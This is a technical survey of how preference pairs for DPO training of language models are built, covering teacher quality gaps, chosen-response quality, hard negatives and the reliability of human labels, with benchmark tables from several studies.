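Geng and colleagues also give a mathematical argument about a learner much simpler than a language model. Each question is a list of $d$ random numbers with a yes-or-no answer. The right answer is yes if the weighted sum of the numbers, with weights $\theta^*$, is positive. The student $\theta_0$ and two teachers, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, answer in the same way with their own weights. A learner's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weight vector and $\theta^*$. The cosine of that angle, $\alpha$, is 1 for a learner that is always right and 0 for one that is guessing.

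For each question, the better teacher's answer becomes the chosen response and the worse teacher's answer the rejected one. If the teachers agree, the two terms cancel and the student learns nothing. If they disagree, one of them must be right. If the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate and make mistakes independently, the chosen response is right and the rejected one wrong on 28% of questions, and the reverse is true on 18%. So 39% of the informative pairs are mislabeled, which still leaves a majority correct.

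On average, each training step moves the student in the direction

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}.$$

Each teacher's direction, scaled to length 1, has a part along the truth, of size $\alpha$, and a part at right angles to it, which is error. Subtracting one from the other leaves $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$ along the truth, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the better one, even if both are poor. It also leaves a mixture of their errors. With $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ for the error parts of student and teachers, the student starts to improve if

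$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle \;>\; 0.$$

The term with $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$ is the useful signal. It grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets better. The other term does harm when the teachers' remaining errors point in the same direction as the student's. In many dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so this term is usually small. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, more than 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of teacher pairs to help.

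In this example, if the teachers' errors are unrelated to each other and to the student's, stopping training at the best point raises the student's accuracy from 80% to only about 80.2%. If training continues indefinitely, the student ends up pointing along $v$, which gives the right answer just 57% of the time. The theorem therefore shows that a weak pair can point in a useful direction, but it does not explain a gain of six points.

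The theorem also assumes easier conditions than those found in practice. It requires teachers whose errors are unrelated to the student's, but language models trained on much the same text probably share many mistakes. The proof uses a loss that leaves out DPO's reference model and the weight DPO gives each pair. In the theorem, a wider gap always gives a stronger signal, but in the experiments with real models the benefit levelled off.

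### The case for the chosen response

Pan and colleagues trained the same Tülu model, but measured quality with a Skywork reward model, whose scores have no fixed range and are mostly negative on their data. They ranked five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, always used the worst as the rejected response, and tested chosen responses at four increasing levels of quality. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 25.8% to 26.7%, 30.9% and 36.5%. The quality gap also widened at each level, so we can't tell from these runs alone whether the better chosen responses or the wider gap caused the improvement.

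They therefore built six more datasets that combine chosen and rejected responses of different quality. The table orders them by the average score of the chosen response. The untrained model's win rate was 12.7.

| Chosen, average score | Rejected, average score | Gap | Win rate, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | −6.53 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | −4.90 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | −8.08 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
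| −3.56 | −4.90 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | −8.61 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | −8.08 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

The win rate falls as the quality of the chosen response falls, regardless of the size of the gap. The set with the widest gap, 4.51, has only the third-highest win rate.

Pan and colleagues found that when the gap was about the same, better pairs gave 8.7 points more with wide gaps (33.0 against 24.3) and 7.1 points more with narrow ones (28.4 against 21.3). This clearly favours a pair scored 9 over 7 to one scored 3 over 1. But the rejected responses improved along with the chosen ones, so the comparison measures the level of the whole pair. With identical chosen responses, widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8.

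The same table also shows the effect of improving the chosen responses while the rejected ones stay fixed. Raising the chosen average from −6.59 to −3.56 lifted the win rate by 7.9 points, and raising it from −3.56 to −2.98 lifted the win rate by 3.2 points. The gap widens by the same amount as the chosen average rises, but the rows with identical chosen responses suggest that the gap accounts for little of the improvement.

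Scores on other benchmarks changed less. On GSM8K, the models trained on the six sets scored between 78.0 and 81.3, against 76.8 without preference training. On IFEval, training on the two sets with the poorest chosen responses lowered the model's score from 74.3 to 73.8 and 72.3, so poor chosen responses can weaken an ability the model already has.

The researchers also give two theoretical reasons for prioritising the quality of the chosen response. One comes from their formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss. If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, that formula reduces to $\pi_w$, the distribution of the chosen responses. DPO would then only imitate the chosen responses, so their quality would limit the model's.

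With a smaller $\beta$, the formula no longer has this ceiling. Suppose 60% of the chosen responses are correct, compared with 50% of the rejected responses and 50% of the reference model's answers. With $\beta = 1$, the best model is correct 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Pan and colleagues used, the odds of a correct answer become $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$ to 1, or about 58 to 1, and the best model is correct 98% of the time. The exponent can amplify a small difference in quality, just as it can amplify a mild preference for length.

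Their theorem that unseen responses gain no probability fails for a model that can generalise, as the bold-heading result shows, so it does not restore the ceiling either. An unseen answer that shares more with the chosen response than with the rejected one tends to gain probability.

Their other argument concerns training in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current model keeps generating new rejected ones. When margins are small, the weight $\sigma(-m)$ is close to one half for every pair. The push away from the rejected responses then averages out to zero, because pushing on every response in proportion to how often the model already gives it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Only the pull toward the chosen responses and a penalty for drifting from the reference model remain, which is nearly SFT. In the experiment, this kind of DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of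 37.6, and plain SFT on the same chosen responses reached 35.8. The argument applies only when the rejected responses come from the model being trained. Geng and colleagues took theirs from a weaker model, so the push away from them had a consistent direction and did not average out.

### How far the two results conflict

The starting model can't explain the difference, since both studies used Tülu-3-8B-SFT. But Geng and colleagues divided log-probabilities by response length and made one pass over the data, while Pan and colleagues used standard DPO and made two passes.

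Much of the apparent conflict over the gap probably comes from the different ranges the studies covered. The curve from the 21 pairings is steep only at narrow gaps, so a study that tested only wider gaps would find, as Pan and colleagues did, that widening the gap adds little. No one has a conversion between GPT-4o's five-point scale and the Skywork scores. But if one reads the Skywork scores as Bradley-Terry rewards, the better answer would win 79% of the time even at Pan and colleagues' narrowest average gap, 1.34. They may never have tested the kind of near-tie that did harm in the 72B-over-32B pairing.

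The findings on the chosen response are harder to reconcile. Geng and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen responses matters little once they are about as good as the student's own. Pan and colleagues saw no such levelling-off on AlpacaEval 2, where moving from their second-best chosen responses to the best added another 5.6 points.

The choice of benchmarks explains part of this. An improvement of 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 adds only 0.8 points to an average over eleven tests. But the same change in the data also raised scores on IFEval and the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU by about 3 points each, so an average would not have hidden the improvement completely. Geng and colleagues also found the opposite on AlpacaEval 2 itself, where training on the weak Qwen pairs gave a score of 36.1, compared with 32.8 for the original Tülu data, which had higher-rated chosen responses.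 The two datasets differ in many ways besides quality, so this comparison is not decisive.

Pan and colleagues' poorer chosen responses may also have been below Tülu's own level, as the losses on IFEval suggest. Some of their gains would then come from raising the chosen responses to the threshold that Geng and colleagues describe. The gains at the top of the range need another explanation, perhaps that the reward model and the AlpacaEval judge give high scores to the same kind of answer.

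Both sets of results support avoiding pairs in which two very strong answers are nearly tied, and pairs in which the chosen response is well below the model's own level. Among the remaining pairs, the evidence for chat quality is better for improving the chosen response than for worsening the rejected one. For average performance across a broad range of abilities, the evidence is split.

### Moderate gaps and near-ties

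A third study of the same Tülu model, *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), recommends a middle course. It drew responses from 17 open models, had a large open model score each response from 0 to 9, and trained with DPO on 30,000 pairs at a time. It recommends a gap of 2 or 3 points, absolute scores of 8 or more, and a mixture of the student's own responses with those of other models. These rules are compatible only if the threshold of 8 applies to just the chosen response, because two responses that both score at least 8 can differ by at most 1 point. On that reading, a pair scored 9 and 7 qualifies, but a pair scored 3 and 1 does not.

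Choosing pairs by these three rules together raised the average over six benchmarks by 2.46 points. This result doesn't show how much the gap alone contributed, but it is evidence against the simplest policy of taking the widest gap available.

The study's results on prompts point in the same direction. For each prompt, He and colleagues computed the variance in the scores of five models' answers. Training on low-variance prompts, where the answers were of similar quality, beat training on high-variance prompts by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard. They conclude that models learn more from fine distinctions. But the low-variance prompts may be ones that all five models answer well, in which case better chosen responses could explain the gain.

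Many builders go further than a moderate minimum and discard all pairs with narrow gaps, because they consider the labels unreliable and the training signal weak. This discards a lot of data, since about half of the pairs in UltraFeedback differ by less than 1 point. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that these pairs are useful and that DPO is the wrong way to train on them.

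To confirm the problem, they first split UltraFeedback into three groups by gap, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and trained LLaMA-3-8B on each sample with DPO. Wider gaps gave higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2. With narrow gaps, the loss fell more slowly and the model separated chosen from rejected responses less well. The groups may also differ in the quality of their chosen responses, for the reason given at the start of this section, so the result does not isolate the effect of the gap.

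MixDPO sorts the pairs from the widest quality gap to the narrowest, trains on the wide ones with DPO, and then switches to SFT on the chosen responses of the rest. With a cut-off of 0.5, the SFT stage covers 7,387 pairs, about 12% of the data. The reasoning is that when two answers are almost equally good, the contrast between them carries little information, but the chosen answer may still be worth imitating. SFT also raises the probability of the chosen response directly, so it avoids likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers that probability.

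| Training of LLaMA-3-8B | Pairs moved to SFT | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after the initial SFT | – | 3.73 | 10.19 |
| DPO | 0 | 9.37 | 16.77 |
| MixDPO, gap below 0.5 | 7,387 | 14.42 | 36.65 |
| MixDPO, cut-off at 1 | 18,653 | 6.48 | 25.47 |
| MixDPO, cut-off at 1.5 | 30,653 | 3.80 | 2.61 |

GPT-4.1 judged these answers, so the numbers are not comparable with win rates from studies that used GPT-4 Turbo. Another team trained and released the model in the DPO row, so it may differ from the MixDPO models in more than how it treats narrow gaps.

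In a more careful comparison, Pang and colleagues ran the same DPO stage on wide-gap pairs, then either continued with DPO on the narrow-gap pairs, stopped, or switched to SFT on the narrow pairs' chosen responses. Switching to SFT gave a clearly better length-controlled win rate than stopping, with little loss in the raw win rate. This is good evidence that the chosen responses in narrow pairs are worth keeping. It is weaker evidence that the benefit is specific to narrow pairs, because a final round of SFT on an equal number of chosen responses from wide pairs might have helped as much.

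The method also beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with Mistral-7B (7.67 against 5.14), with Qwen2.5-7B (3.45 against 2.38), and with a different dataset of 7,000 pairs (9.23 against 2.90). Starting from the stronger LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, it scored 29.47 against DPO's 19.53.

Pang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but one result in their main comparison contradicts this. On Arena-Hard, LLaMA-3-8B won 20.4% of comparisons after plain DPO and 16.6% after MixDPO. With ties counted as half a win, the rate still fell from 31.2% to 26.3%. With Mistral-7B, the two methods were about level on outright wins, at 10.0% and 10.2%. Performance also dropped steeply at higher cut-offs. Moving the 18,653 narrowest pairs to SFT eliminated the model's length-controlled advantage over DPO, so the contrast in pairs with a gap between 0.5 and 1 seems worth keeping.

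### Right over wrong, and less wrong over more wrong

For tasks with a checkable answer, a builder can pair a right response with a wrong one without using scores. Builders usually sample several solutions to a problem, then choose one that reaches the known answer and reject one that doesn't. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) is an early example. The labels are easy to produce and their meaning is clear, although a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

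Two whole solutions usually differ in many ways besides the final answer. Geng and colleagues inspected some of their Qwen pairs and found maths and coding problems that the 3B model got right and the 1.5B model got wrong. They also found prompts where the 3B model worked step by step while the 1.5B model gave only an answer. Tülu's MATH score rose from 31.2 to 42.6 after training on this dataset. Both kinds of pair could have contributed, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

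*Step-DPO* (2024) narrows the gap by pairing single reasoning steps. If a solution is sound for six steps and goes wrong at the seventh, the pair consists of a correct seventh step and the faulty one, and the first six steps become part of the prompt. DPO then acts on the step where the reasoning failed. When whole solutions are paired, DPO also lowers the probability of the rejected solution's sound steps, unless the chosen solution begins with exactly the same words.

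For maths problems, a judge's general score is a poor substitute for a correctness check. Models trained on Pan and colleagues' six datasets differed by up to 11.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but by only 3.3 on GSM8K. One likely reason is that the prompts were mostly general requests rather than maths problems. Another is that a reward model can prefer the better-written of two equally correct solutions.

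The labels do not have to be perfect. Llama 3B solves 75.7% of GSM8K problems and Llama 1B solves 44.4%. If their successes were independent, only the 3B model would be correct on 42% of problems, and only the 1B model on 11%. A rule that always prefers the 3B model's answer would therefore mislabel about one in five of the pairs with exactly one correct answer. The real share is probably lower, because the larger model tends to solve the problems that the smaller one can. Training with this rule still raised Tülu's GSM8K accuracy by 5.5 points.

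On very hard problems, there may be no right answer to choose. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) therefore paired wrong answers with ones that were more wrong. According to Geng and colleagues, the chosen response in each pair was closer to the truth by some measure, and training on these pairs improved performance on a puzzle test of factual knowledge and on writing biographies.

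The theory of two poor teachers does not cover wrong-over-wrong pairs, because it deals with yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers are identical and cancel out. These pairs need a task in which answers can be wrong by degrees, such as a biography with two false dates against one with six. They also carry a risk that right-over-wrong pairs do not. A pair that puts 398 over 4,080 trains the model to favour a particular wrong number. That helps only if the model learns what made 398 the better attempt, such as multiplying digits in the correct places, and applies it elsewhere. Judging which answer is less wrong is also harder than checking a final number. Of the labelling methods that Yao and colleagues compared, one that used GPT-4 as the judge worked best.

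## What weak rejected responses do to training

Suppose a prompt asks for a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even. The chosen response writes the numbers as $2a+1$ and $2b+1$ and shows that their sum is $2(a+b+1)$, which is even. The rejected response could take very different forms.

| Rejected response | What is wrong with it | What the pair can teach |
|---|---|---|
| "Odd the sum the sum the sum" | It is broken | To write fluent text |
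| A proof that writes both numbers as $2a+1$ | It covers only the case where the two numbers are equal | To check that step of the argument |
| A proof that each number is one more than an even number, so the sum is an even number plus 2 | Nothing, so the label is a mistake | To prefer one style of correct proof |

The broken text is a weak negative, meaning it is easy to tell apart from the chosen response. The proof with the false step is a hard negative. It is worse than the chosen response, but a model can reliably tell the two apart only by noticing the error.

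An automatic judge may struggle to tell a hard negative from a good response mislabeled as rejected. Dataset builders can avoid many wrong labels by rejecting only very poor responses, but a model may learn little from the resulting pairs.

### Why an easy pair teaches little

As the first section showed, DPO's weight on a pair falls from 0.5 at the start of training to about 0.007 at an implicit reward margin of 5. A pair whose rejected response is gibberish can reach a large margin quickly, because almost any cue separates the two responses, such as fluency, complete sentences or the presence of an equation. The same cues separate every other pair of this type, so learning from one pair raises the margin on all of them without the model having to learn anything about whether a proof is valid.

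If the rejected response is the proof with the false step, both responses are fluent and contain equations. Those shared features add nothing to the margin, so the pair's gradient weight stays near 0.5 until the model learns to detect a difference between the proofs. If the proofs are also identical up to the false step, training acts only on that step and what follows it.

Pan and colleagues' formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss leads to a similar conclusion. It depends on the ratio of a response's share of the chosen responses to its share of the rejected ones. If every chosen response is a correct proof and every rejected one is gibberish, a flawed proof has a share of zero in both groups. The ratio is then 0/0, so the data do not determine how likely flawed proofs should become. In practice, that depends on how the network generalises. Since a fluent but flawed proof resembles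 a correct proof much more than it resembles gibberish, training may make flawed proofs more likely too.

The DPO loss can also fall without any visible change in the model's answers. Suppose the reference model gives some gibberish a probability of $10^{-100}$, and training lowers this to $10^{-110}$ while leaving the chosen response's probability unchanged. The rejected response's log-ratio is then −23, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 2.3 and the pair's gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.09. By this measure the model has learned most of what it can from the pair, but it never wrote such text before training and still doesn't. Training against flawed proofs is more useful if the model often writes them.

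These are reasons why weak negatives waste training, but not why they would make a model worse. Training on a pair that the model learns nothing from should only use up some computing time and take the place of a better pair.

### The worst of many samples

Builders who sample responses from the model they are training often take five per prompt, score them with a reward model, and pair the best with the worst. With more samples, the best response should get better, but the worst also becomes more extreme. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested up to 200 samples per prompt, and 400 for one model. They used DPO and prompts from UltraFeedback to train a base and an instruction-tuned version of both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

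More samples did not reliably help. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.2% when the pairs came from 5 samples, 46.9% with 20 and 42.0% with 400.

To find out why, the researchers calculated the mean and standard deviation (SD) of the 200 reward scores for each prompt. They picked the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, along with those closest to the mean and to the points 1 and 2 SD above and below it. These seven positions give 21 possible pairings. The researchers trained each of the four models on each pairing, which produced 84 models.

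For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing a response 2 standard deviations above the mean score with one 2 standard deviations below it gave a win rate of 48.2%, 3 points higher than pairing the best and worst of five. The difference was larger among pairs from the same 200 samples. With the highest-scoring response as the chosen one in both cases, replacing the lowest-scoring rejected response with one 2 standard deviations below the mean raised the win rate from 43.1% to 48.1%, so the 5-point gain came from the change in rejected responses.

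The run with 400 samples shows how the result depends on the rejected response's position. Every row uses the highest-scoring response as the chosen one.

| Rejected response | Win rate, length-controlled | Win rate, raw |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| 2 SD below the mean | 49.1 | 50.2 |
| 1 SD below | 48.3 | 49.8 |
| At the mean | 48.2 | 48.8 |
| 1 SD above | 42.3 | 38.4 |
| 2 SD above | 28.4 | 27.8 |

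Xiao and colleagues describe the position 2 SD below the mean as crucial. In this table, however, it beats the mean by only about 1 point, which is a small difference for a test with 805 prompts. The results support a looser rule of avoiding both the extreme bottom of the distribution and responses nearly as good as the chosen one.

The researchers also tried targets 3 and 4 SD below the mean, using 200 samples, and got win rates of 44.1% and 43.6%, close to the result for the lowest-scoring response. This is unsurprising, because 200 samples seldom include a response that far below the mean, so the closest match is usually the lowest-scoring one.

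The 3-point advantage over the usual five-sample method is less certain than the comparisons within the 200 or 400 samples. Xiao and colleagues' own version of the five-sample method reached 45.2%, but they also list an earlier published result of 48.2% for the same starting model, trained with DPO on the best and worst of five. That equals the result of their improved pairing, so differences in training or evaluation between the two studies may be as large as the gain. The comparisons with identical chosen responses do not have this problem.

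It is also unclear why the lowest-scoring responses did harm. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting, because training on pairs with the lowest-scoring rejected responses gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. They argue that the gap between the highest and lowest reward grows with the number of samples until the DPO loss saturates. But this argument treats the reward model's scores as inputs to the DPO loss, which doesn't use them.

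Saturation could still happen later, once the model has learned to separate the responses. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, though, the researchers set $\beta$ to 0.01, so a margin of 5 requires the two log-ratios to differ by 500, compared with 50 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Another possibility is that the lowest-scoring responses share an obvious fault, such as ending too early, and that the model overlearns to avoid it, much as it overlearned bold headings. Testing this would require reading those responses and comparing them with ones that scored slightly higher.

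### When the worst response was the best one to reject

Pan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In the experiment described earlier, they kept the worst of five responses as rejected and varied the chosen one. They also did the reverse, always choosing the best response, with an average reward score of −0.93, and varying the rejected one. The table shows the results on UltraFeedback, along with two other runs that used the same chosen responses. One used SFT, which has no rejected response, and the other, called online DPO, kept sampling new rejected responses from the current model.

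| Rejected response | Average score | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of five | −8.54 | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Fourth | −4.90 | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Third | −4.18 | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Second | −3.22 | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| From the current model | – | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
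| None (SFT) | – | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |

The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 varied by only 2.9 points across the four fixed choices of rejected response, compared with 10.7 points when the researchers varied the chosen response instead. Rejecting the worst response gave the best result on every test except GSM8K. On Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset with 4,603 prompts, the win rate ranged from 19.2% to 20.9%, and rejecting the worst response again gave the highest rate.

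Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the rejected response has a limited effect. The SFT row supports this for chat, since training with no rejected response beat three of the four fixed choices on AlpacaEval 2. On the other tests, however, DPO with the worst response as rejected scored higher than SFT, by about 3 points on MMLU and IFEval and 5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The comparison is not exact because the SFT run used a higher learning rate, but it suggests that the model learned something from the contrast with a poor response that it did not learn from the chosen responses alone.

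Online DPO scored within 1 point of SFT on every test except AlpacaEval 2, where it was 1.8 points ahead. On Open Assistant 2, the win rates were 19.0% for online DPO and 18.7% for SFT. This fits the argument in the previous section that the push away from rejected responses almost averages out when they come from the current model.

On-policy sampling alone is not enough to produce useful rejected responses. A builder also has to select the worse samples. Xiao and colleagues do this by taking rejected responses from the lower part of the reward distribution, so training pushes the model away from them in a consistent direction.

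### How bad the worst response really is

"The worst response" was the worst of five in Pan and colleagues' study and the worst of up to 400 in Xiao and colleagues' study. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average position of the lowest score can be calculated for a sample of any size. The table lists these positions with the win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct when the chosen and rejected responses were the best and worst of all the samples.

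| Samples per prompt | Average position of the lowest score | Win rate, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 SD below the mean | 45.2 |
| 20 | 1.9 SD below | 46.9 |
| 60 | 2.3 SD below | 43.0 |
| 200 | 2.7 SD below | 43.1 |
| 400 | 3.0 SD below | 42.0 |

The win rate drops once the lowest score is more than about two standard deviations below the mean. The highest score also rises as the sample grows, but comparisons with identical chosen responses suggest that the rejected response causes the drop.

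In the 400-sample run, rejected responses worked when they scored between 2 SD below the mean and the mean. The worst of five lies well inside that range, so Pan and colleagues' finding that it is a good response to reject need not conflict with Xiao and colleagues' finding that the worst of several hundred is a bad one.

The smaller differences are also consistent. Pan and colleagues got their lowest win rate by rejecting the second-best response, and Xiao and colleagues found that results get worse somewhere between the mean and 1 SD above it. The second highest of five scores from a normal distribution lies on average 0.5 SD above the mean, which is within that range.

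This calculation fits the data from Pan and colleagues only loosely, because their five responses came from several models of different ability, so the scores need not follow a single normal distribution. In a normal distribution, the average gap between the best and second-best scores would equal the gap between the fourth and the worst. In their data, the top gap is 2.3 points and the bottom gap is 3.6. Their worst responses are therefore poorer than the calculation predicts, and some may be true weak negatives. The studies also used different reward models and starting models, and Pan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. Order statistics could plausibly reconcile the studies' results, but testing this directly would require varying the number of samples within a single setup.

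Based on their findings, Xiao and colleagues propose rejecting the worst of 5 random samples for each prompt and choosing the best of all the samples. They describe the worst of 5 as a stand-in for a response 2 SD below the mean, although it would take about 27 samples for the lowest score to average that low. This probably makes little difference, because results were similar when the rejected response scored anywhere from 2 SD below the mean to the mean.

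With this recipe, AlpacaEval 2 scores generally rose as the number of samples grew from 5 to 200, though Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score dropped slightly between 100 and 200. That model's GSM8K scores ranged from 75.2% to 77.3% with no clear trend, so extra samples may help only with chat.

### How to find harder negatives

The idea of a hard negative is older than preference training. Search engines learn more from documents that look relevant but are not than from documents on an unrelated subject. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, tested whether the same is true of rejected responses. They trained Mathstral-7B, a language model for mathematics, on GSM8K problems with a correct solution as the chosen response. They compared four sources of rejected responses, from easiest to hardest:

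- a random response unrelated to the problem
- a response to a related problem
- a wrong solution sampled at a high temperature
- a wrong solution sampled at a lower temperature

Temperature controls how random a model's sampling is. At a low temperature, the model mostly samples its most probable tokens, so its wrong solutions tend to contain its most common errors. At a high temperature, it also makes errors that are otherwise rare.

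Accuracy on the test problems rose with the difficulty of the rejected responses. The result covers one model and one type of task, but it fits the explanation of why models learn little from easy pairs. A model can recognise an unrelated response by its topic, without learning any arithmetic. When the rejected response is instead a well-written, on-topic solution with an error the model is likely to make, training discourages that error.

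Lowering the temperature too far can hurt results. In a second experiment, Jin and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on general prompts and tested it on AlpacaEval 2. Results improved as they lowered the temperature, then fell when it became much lower, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety in the responses. In their main experiments, they tried temperatures from 0.8 to 1.2 and chose 1.0 for the base version of Mistral-7B and 0.8 for the instruction-tuned version, so the temperature has to be tuned for each model.

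A program can check each final answer in GSM8K, so a hard negative there has a definite error. Most preference data has no such check, so the builder has to rely on a judge's opinion, and judges make more mistakes when the two responses are close in quality. Hard negatives are therefore most attractive where the builder can verify that they are wrong.

For 10% of the prompts, Pan and colleagues had the model write eight responses and compared the best one with the existing chosen response. The better of the two became the chosen response in the new pair, and the other became the rejected response. The original data had paired the best response with the fourth-best. The change raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.5% to 39.4% and accuracy on GSM8K from 80.8% to 82.2%, but lowered the TruthfulQA score from 58.6 to 56.7. Using the model's own responses for 20% of the prompts brought no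 further gain.

This result is encouraging for hard negatives, but it does not isolate their effect, because the procedure also improved the chosen response whenever the model's response won the comparison. The gain on AlpacaEval 2 was only about 2 points when the starting data had poorer chosen responses.

### Prompts that lead to weak responses

Sometimes a rejected response is weak because of the prompt. If a user asks a model to "summarise the text below" and forgets to include the text, even a capable model will probably produce several useless answers. *Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) examined 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts and sampled several responses to each from Llama-3-8B. Clear, complete prompts led to higher scores for both the best and the worst responses. The paper argues that poor prompts do damage both by leaving the builder without a strong chosen response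 and by producing rejected responses so bad that the DPO weight soon becomes small.

One remedy is to rewrite the prompt. The model being trained writes two responses to it. If the lower-scoring response falls below a threshold, GPT-4o rates the prompt on seven criteria, such as clarity and answerability, and revises it. The model then answers the new prompt, and the process can repeat up to three times. In the reported experiments, the threshold selected about 30% of prompts for revision.

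| Training data for Llama-3-8B with DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 11.9 | 5.9 |
| Original prompts, after filtering by reward | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| Revised prompts | 18.8 | 8.9 |

Filtering the original data by reward gave a worse result than using all of it. The poor pairs evidently still helped here, or at least did less harm than losing data did. Someone who finds many weak rejected responses in a dataset may therefore do better to fix the prompts than to delete the pairs.

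The improvement from rewriting prompts was smaller in other tests. With Mistral-7B, the length-controlled win rate rose from 13.0% to 14.6%. When a different reward model labelled the pairs for Llama-3-8B, it rose from 11.7% to 13.9%. Rewriting a prompt changes both responses, so these experiments cannot show how much of the gain came from avoiding weak rejected responses and how much from improving the chosen ones. Lee and colleagues present the two effects as complementary and do not claim to have separated them.

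### When to keep broken responses

A broken response can be the right one to reject if the model produces such text. For example, a model that transcribes scanned documents may get stuck repeating one line until it reaches its length limit. Fluent, complete output is then part of what the builder wants to teach. Making the repetition less likely changes what users see, so the usual objection that the model would never write the rejected response does not apply.

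The falling DPO weight is also less of a problem in this case. Once the model separates normal text from repetition by a wide margin, it has learned much of what the pair was meant to teach, and training can concentrate on other pairs. However, the broken responses should come from the model itself, because artificially scrambled text may look nothing like the model's real failures.

Pairs with weak rejected responses will not teach the model to transcribe accurately. That requires rejected responses that are fluent and complete but contain a mistake, such as an invoice total with one wrong digit.

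## What evidence shows that the chosen response is better

A model can learn more from hard negatives than from broken text, but judges are also most likely to pick the wrong response in pairs that contain them. Anyone who uses hard negatives therefore needs good reasons to believe that each chosen response really is better. Those reasons are separate from any sources or valid argument inside the response, since an answer can be right without references or wrong with many.

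A response can reach the correct answer by a worse method than a response that gets the answer wrong. Suppose a prompt asks a model to reduce 16/64 to its lowest terms. One response crosses out the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom and gets 1/4. Another divides both numbers by 16, miscalculates 64 ÷ 16 as 3, and gets 1/3. The first answer is right, but its method fails on almost every other fraction, while the second response makes one arithmetic error in a sound method.

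A program that checks final answers would choose the first response, which gets the right answer by crossing out digits, and DPO would then make crossing out digits more likely. A judge who grades the reasoning might choose the second, which uses a sound method but slips in the division, and DPO would then make a wrong answer more likely. Each label is correct by its own standard, so the builder has to decide which property to train. To train sound reasoning, it is better to correct the slip and use the corrected solution as the chosen response. Pairing it with the original solution teaches the model to do the division correctly, while pairing it with the crossed-out digits teaches the method, because both answers are then right.

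### Human judgement

Written rules can settle some of these conflicts before annotators start work. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe a dataset from the chip company Nvidia in which three to five people compared most pairs. Annotators had to put instruction-following first, then correctness, then formatting and clarity. They also recorded how strong each preference was, under these rules:

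| Label | When annotators could use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | The responses differ in clarity, formatting or taste, but not in correctness or instruction-following |
| Better | One response is clearly better, but the other may still be appropriate |
| Much better | The difference is large, for example when one answer is correct and the other is not |
| Neither is valid | Neither response follows the instructions or gives a correct answer |

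These rules make the strength label useful for selecting pairs. For example, a builder who wants to teach correctness can drop every "slightly better" pair, because annotators should have used that label only when the two responses were equally correct.

People still disagreed often. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw labels. The team then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs where even those three were far apart or where the average preference rounded to zero. Kappa rose to 0.878 on the remaining 7,118 pairs.

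Removing the labels that disagree raises agreement whether those labels were right or wrong, so the rise doesn't show that the labels became more accurate. If one annotator out of four looks up a date and finds an error that the others missed, this procedure can delete the only label that took the error into account.

One person's ratings can also be inconsistent. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied PRISM, a dataset in which people score model responses from 0 to 100. They found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them, or 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points.

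In 44 of those 136 cases, the prompt, response and model were the same. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The average difference across the 44 cases was 35 points, but Ghafouri and colleagues had selected them because the scores differed by at least 15. The cases therefore show how large an inconsistency can get, but not how often people contradict themselves on identical content.

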